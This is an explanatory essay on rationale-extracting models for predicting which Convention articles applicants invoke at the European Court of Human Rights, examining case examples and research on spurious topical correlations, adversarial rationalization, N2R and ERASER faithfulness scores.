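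### When part of the evidence is enough

The expert noted that part of a gold rationale may be enough to justify an allegation. He marked all the paragraphs that clearly indicate a complaint, and in some cases these overlap. If four paragraphs describe four separate beatings, any one of them could support a complaint under Article 3. A model that selects only two would have an R-precision of at most 50%, although a lawyer might be satisfied with its choice.

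A low score can therefore mean that the model gave a shorter but adequate justification. However, this explains only the paragraphs that the model left out, and the model also selected paragraphs that the expert had not marked. In the example with 20 paragraphs, seven marked by the expert and six selected by the model, an R-precision of 53.6% would mean that about 3.75 of the selected paragraphs were gold and the other two or so were not. This is an illustration with typical numbers, but it suggests that omissions alone do not account for the low agreement.

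A partial selection can also be inadequate when the applicant invoked several articles. If the model selects three gold paragraphs about a beating and none about the detention, it has support for Article 3 but nothing for Article 5. Its R-precision is the same as if the three paragraphs had covered both complaints.

Researchers could test whether a partial selection is good enough by asking a lawyer who sees only the selected text. Chalkidis and colleagues did not do this, but Namazov and colleagues did something similar for violation prediction. They took ten cases, five on Article 6 and five on Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life. Two post-hoc methods, MaRC and ISR, extracted passages to explain a classifier's predictions, and one legal expert marked passages by hand. A second expert, who saw only the passages, judged whether they supported the conclusion that the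 state had violated the Convention and whether they were sufficient to reach it.

ISR's passages failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. The first expert's passages were far more sufficient, even though they totaled only 3,959 tokens, against 5,183 for MaRC's. Short selections alone therefore don't explain the lower scores.

The main complaint was that the passages were hard to understand. The methods often extracted fragments such as "stated that, based", or cut a sentence off just before the important fact. The first expert usually chose whole paragraphs or long stretches of them. The 2021 model also selects whole paragraphs, so it avoids broken sentences, and a lawyer might have judged its selections less harshly.

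## What do the wrongly chosen paragraphs have in common?

Chalkidis and colleagues report that the model selected paragraphs mentioning illness or medical examinations as support for Article 3, and paragraphs mentioning appeals in higher courts as support for Article 5, even when those paragraphs contained no concrete evidence of a violation.

An appendix shows five of the 50 annotated cases, with the expert's paragraphs highlighted, the model's marked with dots, and a short caption about the errors. One of the five, *Knežević*, mainly illustrates the limit on how many paragraphs the model selects. The other four are more informative. Readers can check the captions against the Court's judgments, which set out what the applicants complained about and which facts the judges relied on. Neither the model nor the expert had that information when choosing paragraphs.

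### Why illness and appeals accompany real complaints

Prisoners depend on the state for medical care, so illness in custody easily becomes a legal matter. The European Court of Human Rights' case-law overview *Health care in prison* explains that complaints about prisoners' medical treatment can fall under Article 2, Article 3 or Article 8. Article 2 requires the authorities to provide the care needed to protect a prisoner's life. The Court's *Detention and mental health* (2019) states that a lack of appropriate care for an ill detainee may also breach Article 3. In a 2024 judgment against Russia, the Court dealt with several seriously ill detainees whose main complaint under Article 3 was inadequate treatment. Article 3 is therefore a sensible guess when the facts of a case repeatedly mention doctors, diagnoses and prison hospitals.

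However, illness in prison is not in itself a violation. The European Court of Human Rights' *Prisoners' health-related rights* summarises a case against Greece in which a man's health got worse in detention. The Court found no breach of Article 3 because the evidence did not show that the prison authorities had caused the decline, and they had given him appropriate care. Such a case would still be a positive example for Article 3 in allegation prediction, but the paragraphs recording his treatment would have helped the government more than him.

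Appeals are common for a different reason. Applicants must try the national courts before they go to the European Court of Human Rights. They only have to use remedies that are available and work in practice, as the Court explained in *Brajović and Others v. Montenegro* (2018). In *Rajak v. Montenegro* (2018), it rejected two complaints because the applicant had not first lodged a constitutional appeal. A history of appeals therefore usually shows only that the applicant was entitled to apply.

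Sometimes, though, the way a court handled an appeal is the violation. Article 5 entitles detainees to a speedy court decision on whether their detention is lawful, and Article 6 includes the right to have a civil dispute decided. States don't have to set up courts of appeal for these matters, but if they do, the same guarantees apply there, as the European Court of Human Rights held in *K.I. v. Russia* (2017) for Article 5 and in *Brajović* for Article 6.

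Whether a paragraph supports a complaint or only shares its topic depends on what the applicant has to show. An applicant who complains of medical neglect needs facts showing how his care fell short of what he required, while one who complains of a slow appeal needs the dates when he lodged it and when the court decided it. "The applicant appealed to the Supreme Court" is on topic for the complaint about delay, but it doesn't show that the court was slow.

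### Tuberculosis in *Kaimova v. Russia*

Molda Kaimov, a prisoner in Russia, had tuberculosis before his detention. The news site Caucasian Knot (2017) reported that he received treatment in a pre-trial prison but none in the penal colony where he died on 1 July 2010. The Court found that Russia had failed to protect his life, in violation of Article 2.

An earlier statement of facts from the European Court of Human Rights describes Kaimov's last month. On 2 June he told his mother by phone that he had still received no treatment. About three weeks later, another inmate told her that Kaimov's condition was life-threatening. On 24 June the colony refused to let his lawyer see him, citing his poor health. When the lawyer got in four days later, Kaimov told him he was in the prison hospital but was getting no treatment.

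The model selected paragraph 10 of the judgment, which concerns an earlier stage, when Kaimov told the authorities about his medical history and they gave him medication. It left out paragraphs 16 and 19, which, according to the caption, clearly indicate that his life was at risk and that the authorities paid no attention. Chalkidis and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is sensitive to language about health problems in general, rather than to specific allegations of ill-treatment.

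This is the most convincing of the printed examples. A lawyer might cite paragraph 10 to prove that the authorities knew about the tuberculosis, which would make the later neglect harder to excuse. But it would be strange to cite it without also citing the neglect.

Sensitivity to health language can't fully explain why the model chose paragraph 10 over paragraphs 16 and 19, though, because all three are about a sick man's health. Paragraph 10 may contain more formal medical vocabulary, such as the names of a disease and its drugs, while the neglect came to light in phone calls and conversations that people describe in ordinary words. This is a guess, which the caption neither confirms nor rules out.

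The model may have selected paragraph 10 for something other than its own words. Information passes between paragraphs before the model selects any of them, so the neglect described in later paragraphs could have contributed to paragraph 10's score.

The example also does not quite fit the general diagnosis. Chalkidis and colleagues link the health cue to Article 3, and the caption refers to ill-treatment, but the violation in *Kaimova* concerned the right to life under Article 2. The mismatch is minor, since poor medical care in prison can breach either article.

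### Higher courts in *Brajović v. Montenegro*

*Brajović* began with a dispute over legal costs. Six injured parties in a criminal case asked for 2,705.70 euros in costs. The High Court in Podgorica, the trial court, convicted the defendant in October 2008 but awarded them only 505.70 euros. They appealed in March 2009, and the Court of Appeal never ruled on their appeal. They complained to the European Court of Human Rights under Article 6 that Montenegro had denied them access to a court, and the judges unanimously agreed.

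In the caption, Chalkidis and colleagues criticise the model's selection of paragraphs 10, 13, 18 and 21, which they think shows that it is sensitive to mentions of higher courts. They suggest that the model "probably follows poor (greedy) reasoning" in which an appeal to higher courts means the state must have mishandled the case. They think a better inference would connect the first trial in paragraph 8 with the later proceedings in paragraphs 20 to 22. Their wording is garbled, but they seem to mean that no verdict came within a reasonable time.

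However, the applicants' complaint was that a higher court had never decided their appeal. Some paragraphs about higher courts are exactly what a lawyer would need to support it:

| Paragraph | What happened | Use in the case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The applicants appealed about their costs, and the High Court forwarded the appeal to the Court of Appeal | This is the appeal that went unanswered |
| 13 | The President of the Supreme Court told them that their appeal was still awaiting a ruling | The judges cited it when they found a violation |
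| 18 | A civil court rejected their claim for compensation from the state | It mattered to whether the complaint was admissible |
| 21 | The High Court ordered payment of the original 505.70 euros | The government used it to argue that the application was late |

Paragraphs 10 and 13 are good choices. Paragraphs 18 and 21 are better examples of the suspected error, especially 21, which mentions the High Court and uses the word "appeal" only to record a payment that nobody appealed against.

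The caption inconsistently lists paragraph 21 both among the model's poor choices and in the better inference. The dots in the figure seem to show that the model also selected paragraph 22, although the caption implies that the model missed it. The judges cited paragraph 22 when they found a violation, because in it the High Court confirms that the Court of Appeal had not ruled. Paragraph 16 is the plainest evidence, since it states that the Court of Appeal had apparently not ruled on the appeal. The caption doesn't mention it as a paragraph the model selected or should have selected.

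There is a further difficulty with using this case as evidence of a higher-court cue. Of the 18 paragraphs describing the circumstances of the case, 14 name the High Court, the Court of Appeal, the Supreme Court or the Constitutional Court. If someone drew four paragraphs at random, the chance that all four would name at least one of these courts is

$$\frac{14}{18} \times \frac{13}{17} \times \frac{12}{16} \times \frac{11}{15} \approx 0.33$$

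or about one in three. A model with no interest in higher courts could easily have produced the same pattern.

The complaint, the judgment and the caption in *Brajović* all concern the fairness of legal proceedings, the subject of Article 6. The case therefore also provides no direct evidence about Article 5, which the general diagnosis links to appeals.

### Missed detention in *K.I. v. Russia*

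The main error in *K.I.* is an omission. Tajikistan had charged K.I., a Tajik national living in Russia, with taking part in an extremist religious movement. Russian authorities arrested him in Moscow in November 2013, and a district court extended his detention in December and again in April 2014. Russia eventually refused to extradite him and released him in October 2014, but rearrested him the same day for breaking migration rules. He complained under Article 3 that he risked ill-treatment if Russia sent him to Tajikistan, and under Article 5 about his detention.

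The model selected only paragraphs about ill-treatment and did not predict Article 5. According to the caption, it should have selected paragraphs 9, 11, 13 and 20, which cover the arrest, the two extensions and the fact that he was still in detention in 2015. Chalkidis and colleagues conclude that the model failed to predict Article 5 because it had not extracted these paragraphs. This fits the design, because the classifier is supposed to work from the selection, but the shared training makes the cause harder to isolate. If the model had never strongly associated this kind of detention with Article 5, it would probably not have selected those paragraphs.

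The size limit offers a simpler explanation. The facts of *K.I.* have 17 paragraphs, so a target of 30% allows the model to select about five. In the judgment, exactly five paragraphs refer to how Tajikistan would treat him or to the risk of ill-treatment: 10, 18, 19, 21 and 22. If the model selected most of these, it could select few about the detention. Paragraph 19 also mentions Article 3, because a Russian court had dismissed K.I.'s claims under it, so a model could predict the correct label from that paragraph without using the events at all.

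The outcome is also relevant to the supposed link between appeals and Article 5. The European Court of Human Rights found that the extensions of K.I.'s detention did not violate Article 5, because the detention it examined had lasted less than eight months and the authorities had pursued the extradition diligently throughout. But it found that the courts had taken too long, 49 and 79 days, to decide his appeals against detention. Translating documents into Tajik took most of that time, and the Court held the state responsible because the Russian courts had hired the translation agency.

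Paragraphs 12 and 14 give the dates of those two appeals and the decisions on them. They directly support the part of the Article 5 complaint that succeeded, but the caption does not list them among the paragraphs the model should have selected. Selecting them would have been correct, though it could have looked like the higher-court error. The extensions in paragraphs 11 and 13 are still good evidence for allegation prediction, because K.I. complained about them too and the task covers complaints whether or not they succeeded.

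### Land titles in *Rajak v. Montenegro*

Đorđe Rajak was involved in three disputes at once. In 2012 a court ordered his employer to re-allocate building plots, but nobody enforced the judgment. In 2013 he started administrative proceedings to remove competing titles from the land register. He had also been suing the same company since 2003 for reinstatement and damages. He complained under Article 6 about the unenforced judgment and about the length of the other two proceedings.

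The model selected paragraph 11, which records the start of the land register proceedings. In the caption, Chalkidis and colleagues write that this paragraph does not indicate a plausible violation. They suggest that the model selected it to support its additional prediction of Article 1 of Protocol 1, the protection of property. The judgment does not address any complaint under that article.

If their explanation is right, the paragraph fits the model's prediction, but the prediction is wrong. In the invented case of the prisoner with asthma, the model correctly predicted Article 3 but chose a paragraph that didn't support it. A lawyer comparing only the selected paragraphs would count both as the same kind of mistake. They might need different corrections, since in *Rajak* the model would first need to stop predicting a property complaint.

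However, paragraph 11 can also support Article 6. Rajak complained that the land register proceedings had taken too long, and this paragraph gives the date they began. The European Court of Human Rights later rejected that complaint because he had not tried a constitutional appeal, but he had still alleged it. Since the model makes one selection for all 40 articles, its output cannot show whether paragraph 11 contributed to the property prediction, the Article 6 prediction or both.

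The caption's account of the evidence is also doubtful. It cites paragraphs 5, 18 and 19 as the basis for the complaint about delay. If the paragraph numbers are correct, the caption combines the start of one dispute with the end of another. Paragraph 5 is about the 2012 judgment on the building plots, while paragraphs 18 and 19 are about the end of the lawsuit from 2003, which begins in paragraph 15.

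The Court found a violation only in the 2003 lawsuit. It had lasted more than 12 years and 11 months within the period the judges could consider, and the government offered no explanation for the delay. Neither paragraph 15 nor paragraph 18 is enough by itself to support this complaint, so a model has to match the two and ignore similar dates and courts from the other disputes. In *K.I.*, by contrast, a single sentence gives the dates of both an appeal and the decision, so a model that judged each paragraph separately could still find the delay.

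### How common are these errors?

The study prints only one case to illustrate each cue, *Kaimova* for health and *Brajović* for higher courts. One legal expert marked the paragraphs and may have seen the same patterns in many of the other 45 annotated cases. But the study does not count the errors by type, so these two cues could account for most of the wrongly selected paragraphs or only for a small, memorable share.

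A useful count would compare the wrongly selected paragraphs with all the paragraphs the expert left unmarked. Suppose that 40% of the wrongly selected paragraphs mention an appeal. That would suggest a preference for appeals if only 15% of the unmarked paragraphs mentioned one, but it would mean very little if 40% of them did too. Without this comparison, it would be easy to see a preference that isn't there in cases like *Brajović*, where nearly every paragraph names a higher court.

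Chalkidis and colleagues word the captions cautiously. The model "seems to be sensitive" to higher courts in *Brajović*, and they "believe" that it selected paragraph 11 of *Rajak* because of the property prediction. They did not test these readings by changing the suspected words and checking whether the selection or the prediction changed. There are also slips in the captions beyond the mix-up in *Rajak*, such as the one for *Kaimova*, which carries the application number of *K.I.*

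The sparsity target could produce topical errors even in a model that ranked the paragraphs perfectly. If a case has 20 paragraphs and the expert marked only three, a model that meets the 30% target selects six, so at least three of its choices are wrong. The extra paragraphs would probably be the unmarked ones most closely related to the complaint, such as a visit to a doctor or an earlier appeal. On average the expert marked more than the target share, so the target cannot explain most of the disagreement, but it could explain individual examples.

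Some of the errors may also be accidents of one training run. On the full test set, the model with the singularity loss had an average R-precision of 43.3 against the silver rationales, with a reported spread of 2.3 points. The sparsity-only model averaged 39.0, with a spread of 3.9. These spreads probably come from repeated training, and if so, the same design can select noticeably different paragraphs from one run to the next. Each figure shows only one set of selections, so a reader cannot tell whether another run would also have selected paragraph 10 in *Kaimova*.

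The diagnosis is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about some of the errors. *Kaimova* supports the health cue fairly well, but the printed evidence for the higher-court cue is much weaker.

### Nationality and other personal characteristics

Chalkidis and colleagues also considered whether the model might rely on demographic characteristics. They saw no such bias in the selected paragraphs but could not rule it out in the vectors that the model computes from them. Reading the paragraphs would not be enough to find it, because a paragraph may describe a violation and also mention the applicant's nationality, and the prediction could depend on either.

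A model has many chances to learn such associations from the data. Six states account for 565 of the 1,000 test cases, and Russia alone for 229. If applicants from one country tend to invoke a particular article, the name of a city or a national court could help the model predict that article.

Nationality can be legally relevant, too. In *K.I.*, the European Court of Human Rights treated people whom Tajikistan wanted on religious or political charges as a vulnerable group at real risk of ill-treatment. A reference to the Tajik authorities therefore helped support the applicant's complaint under Article 3. A model trained on many cases like *K.I.* might still associate the same reference with Article 3 in a dispute over unpaid wages, where it would be legally irrelevant.

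## Why does training reward topical words?

Training usually rewards a model for selecting whatever text best predicts the label, and a mention of illness may predict Article 3 better than a description of ill-treatment does. Selecting the text may also create links between text and label that were not in the data. Researchers have studied both mechanisms mostly on beer and hotel reviews, but have not yet shown that either caused the errors in the human rights model.

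### Selecting the most informative text

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a label $Y$ and a selected text $Z$, it is

$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, which is the average uncertainty about it before anyone reads the text, and $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains after reading the selection. For a yes-or-no label that is "yes" with probability $p$, the entropy in bits is

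$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion picks the text $Z$ that has the highest mutual information with the label $Y$, written $I(Y;Z)$, within a length limit. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) calls it the most commonly used criterion for rationales.

In practice, training programs minimise cross-entropy, the same kind of penalty that the human rights model uses as its classification loss. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu and colleagues set out the connection by splitting the cross-entropy into two parts:

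$$H_c(Y,\hat{Y} \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) + D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid Z)\,\|\,P(\hat{Y} \mid Z)\big)$$

The second part measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. An ideally trained predictor brings it to zero, which leaves $H(Y \mid Z)$. Since the selection cannot change $H(Y)$, the selection with the lowest achievable cross-entropy also has the highest mutual information. The human rights model only approximates this goal, because it has other losses and lets information pass between paragraphs.

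The formula contains only probabilities, so it can't represent why a text and a label go together. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with a beer review whose label is a positive score for smell. The review has one sentence about the smell, one about the taste and one about the beer overall. They choose the probabilities so that each sentence agrees with the label 90% of the time, which gives each one about 0.53 bits of information about the label. Only the sentence about smell explains the score, but MMI gives no reason to prefer it. Their own method also requires the link between text and label to stay the same across different groups of data.

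### A hundred invented cases

A correlate can also outperform the real reason. Suppose that a training set has 100 cases and that the applicants invoked Article 3 in 20 of them, which is close to the proportion in Chalkidis and colleagues' data (1,740 of about 9,000). Health terms such as "hospital" and "diagnosis" occur in 18 of the 20 Article 3 cases and in 8 of the other 80. One recognisable wording of ill-treatment, perhaps "beaten by police officers", occurs in 12 of the 20 and in none of the other 80.

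| Feature | Cases with it | Of these, Article 3 | Cases without it | Of these, Article 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health terms | 26 | 18 | 74 | 2 |
| Wording of ill-treatment | 12 | 12 | 88 | 8 |

Before reading anything, the uncertainty about the label is $H(0.2)$, or about 0.722 bits. For the health terms, the remaining uncertainty is

$$0.26 \times H\!\left(\tfrac{18}{26}\right) + 0.74 \times H\!\left(\tfrac{2}{74}\right) \approx 0.26 \times 0.890 + 0.74 \times 0.179 \approx 0.364$$

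so they carry $0.722 - 0.364 \approx 0.36$ bits about the label. For the wording, it is

$$0.12 \times H(1) + 0.88 \times H\!\left(\tfrac{8}{88}\right) \approx 0 + 0.88 \times 0.439 \approx 0.387$$

so the wording carries $0.722 - 0.387 \approx 0.34$ bits. A selector that can keep only one of the two takes the health terms. It does so even though the wording never occurs outside Article 3 cases, whereas 8 of the 26 cases with health terms have nothing to do with Article 3. The wording loses because eight Article 3 cases lack it.

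The training loss also ranks the health terms above the wording. With natural logarithms, the lowest possible average cross-entropy is about 0.252 from the health terms and 0.268 from the wording. Accuracy reverses this ranking, because a program that answered "yes" whenever it found a health term would make 10 errors in the 100 cases, while one that relied on the wording would make 8. The health terms have the higher F1, at 0.78 against 0.75.

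The margin is also small. If the wording occurred in 13 of the 20 cases instead of 12, it would carry 0.37 bits and the selector would choose it, even though the law would be the same in both datasets.

Since the outcome depends on frequencies, researchers can change it by changing the data. In *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time* (2022), Plyler, Green and Chi add an altered copy of each text, in which the real reason and the label are reversed but everything else stays the same. If someone did this perfectly for the 100 cases, health terms would occur in 52 of the 200 texts, 26 with the Article 3 label and 26 without it. The other 148 texts would also split evenly, so the health terms would carry no information about the label. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) builds on this idea, and notes that a selector sometimes picks the spurious signal when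 that signal is highly informative about the label. However, whoever alters the texts must first know which passages contain the real reason, and a court judgment is much harder to rewrite convincingly than a beer review.

### Frequent topics, varied complaints

Allegation prediction seems likely to produce numbers like those in the example. A topic tends to have a small, stable vocabulary, while people can describe the same complaint in many ways. The facts of *Kaimova v. Russia*, the case of the prisoner who died of tuberculosis, show both. The word "tuberculosis" appears in at least five paragraphs, but the wording for the neglect changes each time: "no treatment had been given to him", the medical staff paid "absolutely no attention to his condition", "no medical care was being given to him", and he had not received his medicines because the prison hospital did not have them.

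The model selected paragraph 10, which mentions tuberculosis, a chest X-ray and "first-line medication", over paragraphs 16 and 19, which use more ordinary terms such as "poor health" and "medical care". This fits the idea that the model tends to select paragraphs with stable topical words, but doesn't prove that those words caused the selection.

Topical words are also redundant. A sick prisoner's case may mention doctors in ten paragraphs, so a selector can pick up the topic from almost any of them. The human rights model still reached a micro-F1 of 55.9 from the paragraphs it had not selected, which shows some of this redundancy.

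The label contributes to the problem because it records only whether the applicant complained. The difference between treatment and no treatment matters a great deal to a lawyer, but it is much less useful for predicting this label. More training data would not stop training from rewarding topical words, because the topic is a large part of what determines the label in allegation prediction.

Predicting 40 articles at once may strengthen the effect. A paragraph about illness can lower the loss for all three articles that cover medical care in prison, while a paragraph about a beating mostly helps with Article 3. When the model selects only one paragraph per case, it could pick one that is slightly informative about several articles over one that is strongly informative about a single article.

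The example exaggerates by treating the wording of a complaint as a fixed string. BERT represents text by meaning as well as by exact words, so after training on 1,740 Article 3 cases, it could probably recognise many descriptions of a beating as similar. How much varied wording hurts such a model is an open question, but it would hurt a model that only counts words considerably more.

### Correlations that selection creates

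Health terms were already linked to Article 3 before anyone trained a model. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that a classifier that extracts rationales can also create correlations, even in data that has none.

Their argument starts with what they call a trivial pattern, a piece of text $T$ that is independent of the label $Y$ in the original data, so $P(Y \mid T) = P(Y)$. A full stop in a beer review is an example. The predictor receives only the text $Z$ that the generator $g$ selects from each review, and the generator has access to the whole review when it selects. The predictor therefore learns $P(Y \mid Z, g)$, and a pattern that is independent of the label in the reviews can still be associated with it in the selections.

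Take 50 positive and 50 negative reviews, all of which contain both full stops and commas. Early in training, the generator happens to select a full stop from 30 of the positive reviews and 20 of the negative ones, and a comma from the rest. Three events can then follow:

1. The predictor finds that 60% of the selected full stops come from positive reviews, so it treats a full stop as weak evidence for "positive".
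2. The generator can now lower the loss by selecting full stops from more of the positive reviews and commas from more of the negative ones.
3. The link in the selections gets stronger, so the predictor relies on it more.

If this continues to the end, the predictor gets every label right from punctuation alone. The mutual information between selection and label rises from about 0.03 bits to 1 bit, although full stops in the reviews themselves remain uninformative. Liu and colleagues give a real example, which they call cherry-picked, in which a model correctly predicted a positive rating for a beer's appearance but selected only a full stop as evidence.

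This is the same failure as the degeneration described in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, where a generator and a predictor develop a code. The newer study explains that the code arises because the sample of selected texts and labels depends on the generator, whereas earlier researchers had treated it as a fair sample of the data.

### The random-pattern experiment

Liu and colleagues tested whether a predictor would learn from meaningless selections. They first trained a generator only to satisfy the limits on length and continuity, so it selected 10% of each review without regard to the label. They then trained a predictor on these selections, using reviews labelled for the beer's aroma. The predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, close to that of a predictor trained on the full reviews.

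To test whether a random tenth of a review contains enough opinion to reveal the label, the researchers gave the same selections to the predictor that had trained on full reviews. Its accuracy was about 58%, not much above the 50% expected from guessing. They conclude that the selections contained very little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned trivial patterns.

The experiment supports only part of the argument. This generator was not trained on the labels, so it could not have developed a code with the predictor. A simpler explanation for the 95% is that the predictor memorised accidental features of particular training examples. Its poor performance on new reviews, which the researchers also report, fits that explanation. The 58% may be somewhat too low, because the predictor was trained on complete reviews and had no practice with fragments. The experiment does show that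 high training accuracy is no evidence that the selected text is meaningful.

A second test examines the proposed mechanism more directly. The researchers trained an attacker network to select text from each review that would make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats full stops as positive, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review. The attacker succeeded very often against an ordinary rationale-extracting classifier. This doesn't prove that the predictor relied on trivial patterns, because reviews often contain mixed opinions. The attacker could also succeed by selecting a genuine complaint about the taste from a review that praises the smell.

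### Training against the attacker

The remedy uses the attacker during training. In alternate steps, the attacker learns to find text that reverses the prediction, and the predictor learns to assign 50% to each label when given that text. If the attacker keeps finding full stops, the predictor learns to ignore them, and selecting them no longer helps the generator.

The danger is that the attacker may find real evidence, in which case the predictor would learn to ignore that as well. Liu and colleagues show that this need not ruin the predictor. Suppose that a genuinely positive comment appears in a share $P_1$ of the positive reviews and a share $P_2$ of the negative ones. Even if the attacker always selects it from negative reviews that contain it, the predictor settles on a probability of

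$$1 - \frac{P_2}{2(P_1 + P_2)}$$

that the comment is positive. If positive comments are at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, this is never below 0.75. With shares of 90% and 30%, it would be 0.875.

With the remedy, the attacker's success rate fell to around 50%, and the selections overlapped more with the words that human annotators had marked. The researchers compared two models on three aspects of beer, with three selection sizes for each aspect. For the standard 2016 design, the F1 of the selected words rose in all nine settings, by 0.9 to 9.0 points. On three sets of hotel reviews, it rose by 4.6 to 13.6 points. The researchers also added the remedy to a stronger model called FR, in which the generator and the predictor share an encoder. The gains were mostly smaller, from 0.2 to 6.9 points, although a BERT version of FR gained 2.4 to 7.2 points.

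These text experiments used a single random seed, the number that determines the starting values and other random choices in training, so some of the gains could be luck. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, largely the same researchers repeated the comparison with five seeds and a selection size of about 15%. The average F1 scores were much closer:

| Reviews | Standard design | With the attacker |
|---|---|---|
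| Beer appearance | 66.5 | 67.1 |
| Beer aroma | 65.8 | 67.6 |
| Hotel service | 46.8 | 47.1 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 | 36.5 |

The remedy still scored higher each time, but by less than two points. On beer aroma, the standard design's scores had a standard deviation of 10.4 points, so a single run could easily give a misleading comparison. The remedy probably helps a little on average, and the largest gains in the first study may not be typical.

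All the beer experiments used the version of the data from which Lei and colleagues had removed the strongest links between aspects. This was a sensible choice because it separates correlations the model creates from those already in the data. The human rights cases have not been cleaned this way, so both kinds could occur together. The remedy would also need a different neutral answer for Article 3, about 19%, which is its frequency in the training cases. An answer of 50% would train the model to overestimate the chance of ill-treatment in paragraphs that contain nothing relevant.

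### Diminishing returns

In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu and colleagues criticise the information goal for a different reason. Once a selector has found part of the evidence, the rest adds little information, so training provides only a weak signal to look for it. Their example is a restaurant review that contains both "The food is very delicious" and "I like it very much". Either sentence shows that the review is positive, so a selector that has found one gains almost nothing from adding the other.

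Formally, the value of a second piece of evidence $R_2$, given the first piece $R_1$, is

$$I(Y;R_2 \mid R_1) = I(Y;R_1,R_2) - I(Y;R_1)$$

and this is often less than $I(Y;R_2)$, its value alone. It isn't always less, as the researchers acknowledge, since two facts can be informative only in combination. The start and end dates of a lawsuit are like that, because neither date shows a delay by itself.

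The same effect can help a topical word stay selected if the selector picks it first. In the 100 invented cases, suppose the wording of ill-treatment occurs only in cases that also have health terms. The two features together carry about 0.45 bits. A selector that already has the health terms therefore gains only 0.09 bits from adding the wording, although the wording alone is worth 0.34. It would still add the wording if it had room, and the human rights model usually has room for several paragraphs. But the incentive is only about a quarter as large, and in real training a small incentive can be obscured by the other losses and random variation.

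To measure the effect on real text, the researchers took the words that humans had marked as evidence in beer and hotel reviews, replaced some of them with random words from the same review, and gave the result to a trained predictor. As the share of marked words rose from zero, the predictor's loss fell quickly at first, but on the aroma reviews it fell more slowly once the share passed about 60%. Training therefore gives a selector that has found more than half of the evidence much less reward for finding the rest.

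The study's alternative trains the selector to choose text that makes the predictor's internal vector as long as possible, while the predictor still learns by cross-entropy. This vector tends to be long when the network has learned to use the input and near zero when the input is unfamiliar. In a toy example from the study, the network is a single matrix with four rows. The first row is all ones and the last is all zeros. Multiplying the input $(1,0,0,0)$ by this matrix gives the first row, $(1,1,1)$, which has a length of $\sqrt{3}$. The input $(0,0,0,1)$ gives the last row, which has a length of zero. In the experiment with replaced words, the length of the predictor's vector kept growing as the share of marked words increased, and it grew faster towards the end.

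The method, which the researchers call N2R, improved the average F1 of the selected words on all four sets of reviews, and combining it with the information goal improved it further:

| Reviews | Information goal | N2R | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer aroma | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

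On film reviews, which average 774 words and so are closer in length to a court case, N2R scored 37.4 and the standard design scored 24.1. The 24.1 figure comes from another team's experiments, so the comparison is less reliable.

Another test, classifying photographs of birds as waterbirds or landbirds, involves a topical shortcut like the one suspected in the human rights model. In one printed example, the standard design selected a small part of the bird and much of the water, whereas N2R selected the whole bird. Over the full test set, the F1 for overlap with the bird's outline was 35.0 with the standard design and 49.1 with N2R.

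This is encouraging, but the method does not specifically exclude correlates. The selector selects whatever the predictor has learned to use, so if that includes mentions of water or illness, those will produce long vectors too. N2R mainly addresses incomplete selections, so it could help a human rights model find the evidence it currently leaves out. Its effect on the topical paragraphs the model wrongly includes is less certain.

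*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024), an earlier study by the same group, deals with correlates more directly. It proposes selecting the text whose removal most changes what the remaining text indicates about the label. Removing a spurious feature should change nothing as long as the real reason is still there, so the feature would count as noise. In the 100 invented cases, this holds only if the remaining text shows every ill-treatment complaint. Among the 88 cases without the recognisable wording, applicants invoked Article 3 in 6 of the 14 with health terms but in only 2 of the 74 without them. If the model can't recognise the other ways of describing ill-treatment, removing the health terms changes the prediction, and the method would keep them.

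### Which mechanism fits the human rights errors?

Neither of the 2025 studies used court cases. Chalkidis and colleagues did not measure how much information health terms or mentions of appeals carry about each article, and they did not check whether selection had created new correlations. Both mechanisms are therefore only possible explanations for the human rights errors.

The information goal fits the evidence better because it predicts that the wrongly selected paragraphs will be on topic, as the legal expert reported. A correlation created by selection could involve any paragraph, such as the customary one on where the applicant was born, but the model left that paragraph out in *Knežević*, *K.I.* and *Brajović*. Three cases are too few to rule out this second mechanism. Selection could also strengthen an existing correlation, for instance if the model learned to select medical paragraphs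 more consistently from Article 3 cases than from others.

Two features of the human rights model may also make a code less likely. First, selection and classification share an encoder, as in FR, which the attacker study describes as the strongest earlier remedy for degeneration. This may partly explain why Chalkidis and colleagues got better rationales with a shared encoder than with two separate ones (an F1 of 39.0 against 29.3 on the silver rationales), though both scores varied widely between runs. Second, the version with the singularity loss also learns to classify from randomly drawn paragraphs, in which the applicant's birthplace appears equally often whatever the generator would have chosen.

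Poor explanations can also arise without a trained selector. Namazov and colleagues used post-hoc methods to explain a classifier that had learned from the full facts, so no generator could have distorted its training data. Their legal expert still rejected most of the passages these methods selected. But many of these were broken fragments, so the study gives little indication of whether the classifier had learned to rely on topical words.

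## Can standard explanation scores detect the problem?

Researchers usually check an explanation with two scores, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which measure how much a model's prediction depends on the selected text. Neither score can detect a legally irrelevant reason, because both come from the model's probabilities. Namazov and colleagues had a legal expert judge passages selected by the method with the best scores, and the expert rejected most of them.

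### Two scores from four probabilities

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that give rationales, defines both scores. Let $p(x)$ be the probability the model assigns to its predicted label given the full text $x$. $R$ is the rationale, and $x \setminus R$ is the text without it.

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus R)$$

If the rationale is enough for the prediction, the probability hardly falls when the model reads nothing else, so low sufficiency is good. If the rationale contains most of what the model uses, the probability falls a lot without it, so high comprehensiveness is good. The benchmark paper did not claim that these were the best measures, and it called how to measure faithfulness an open question.

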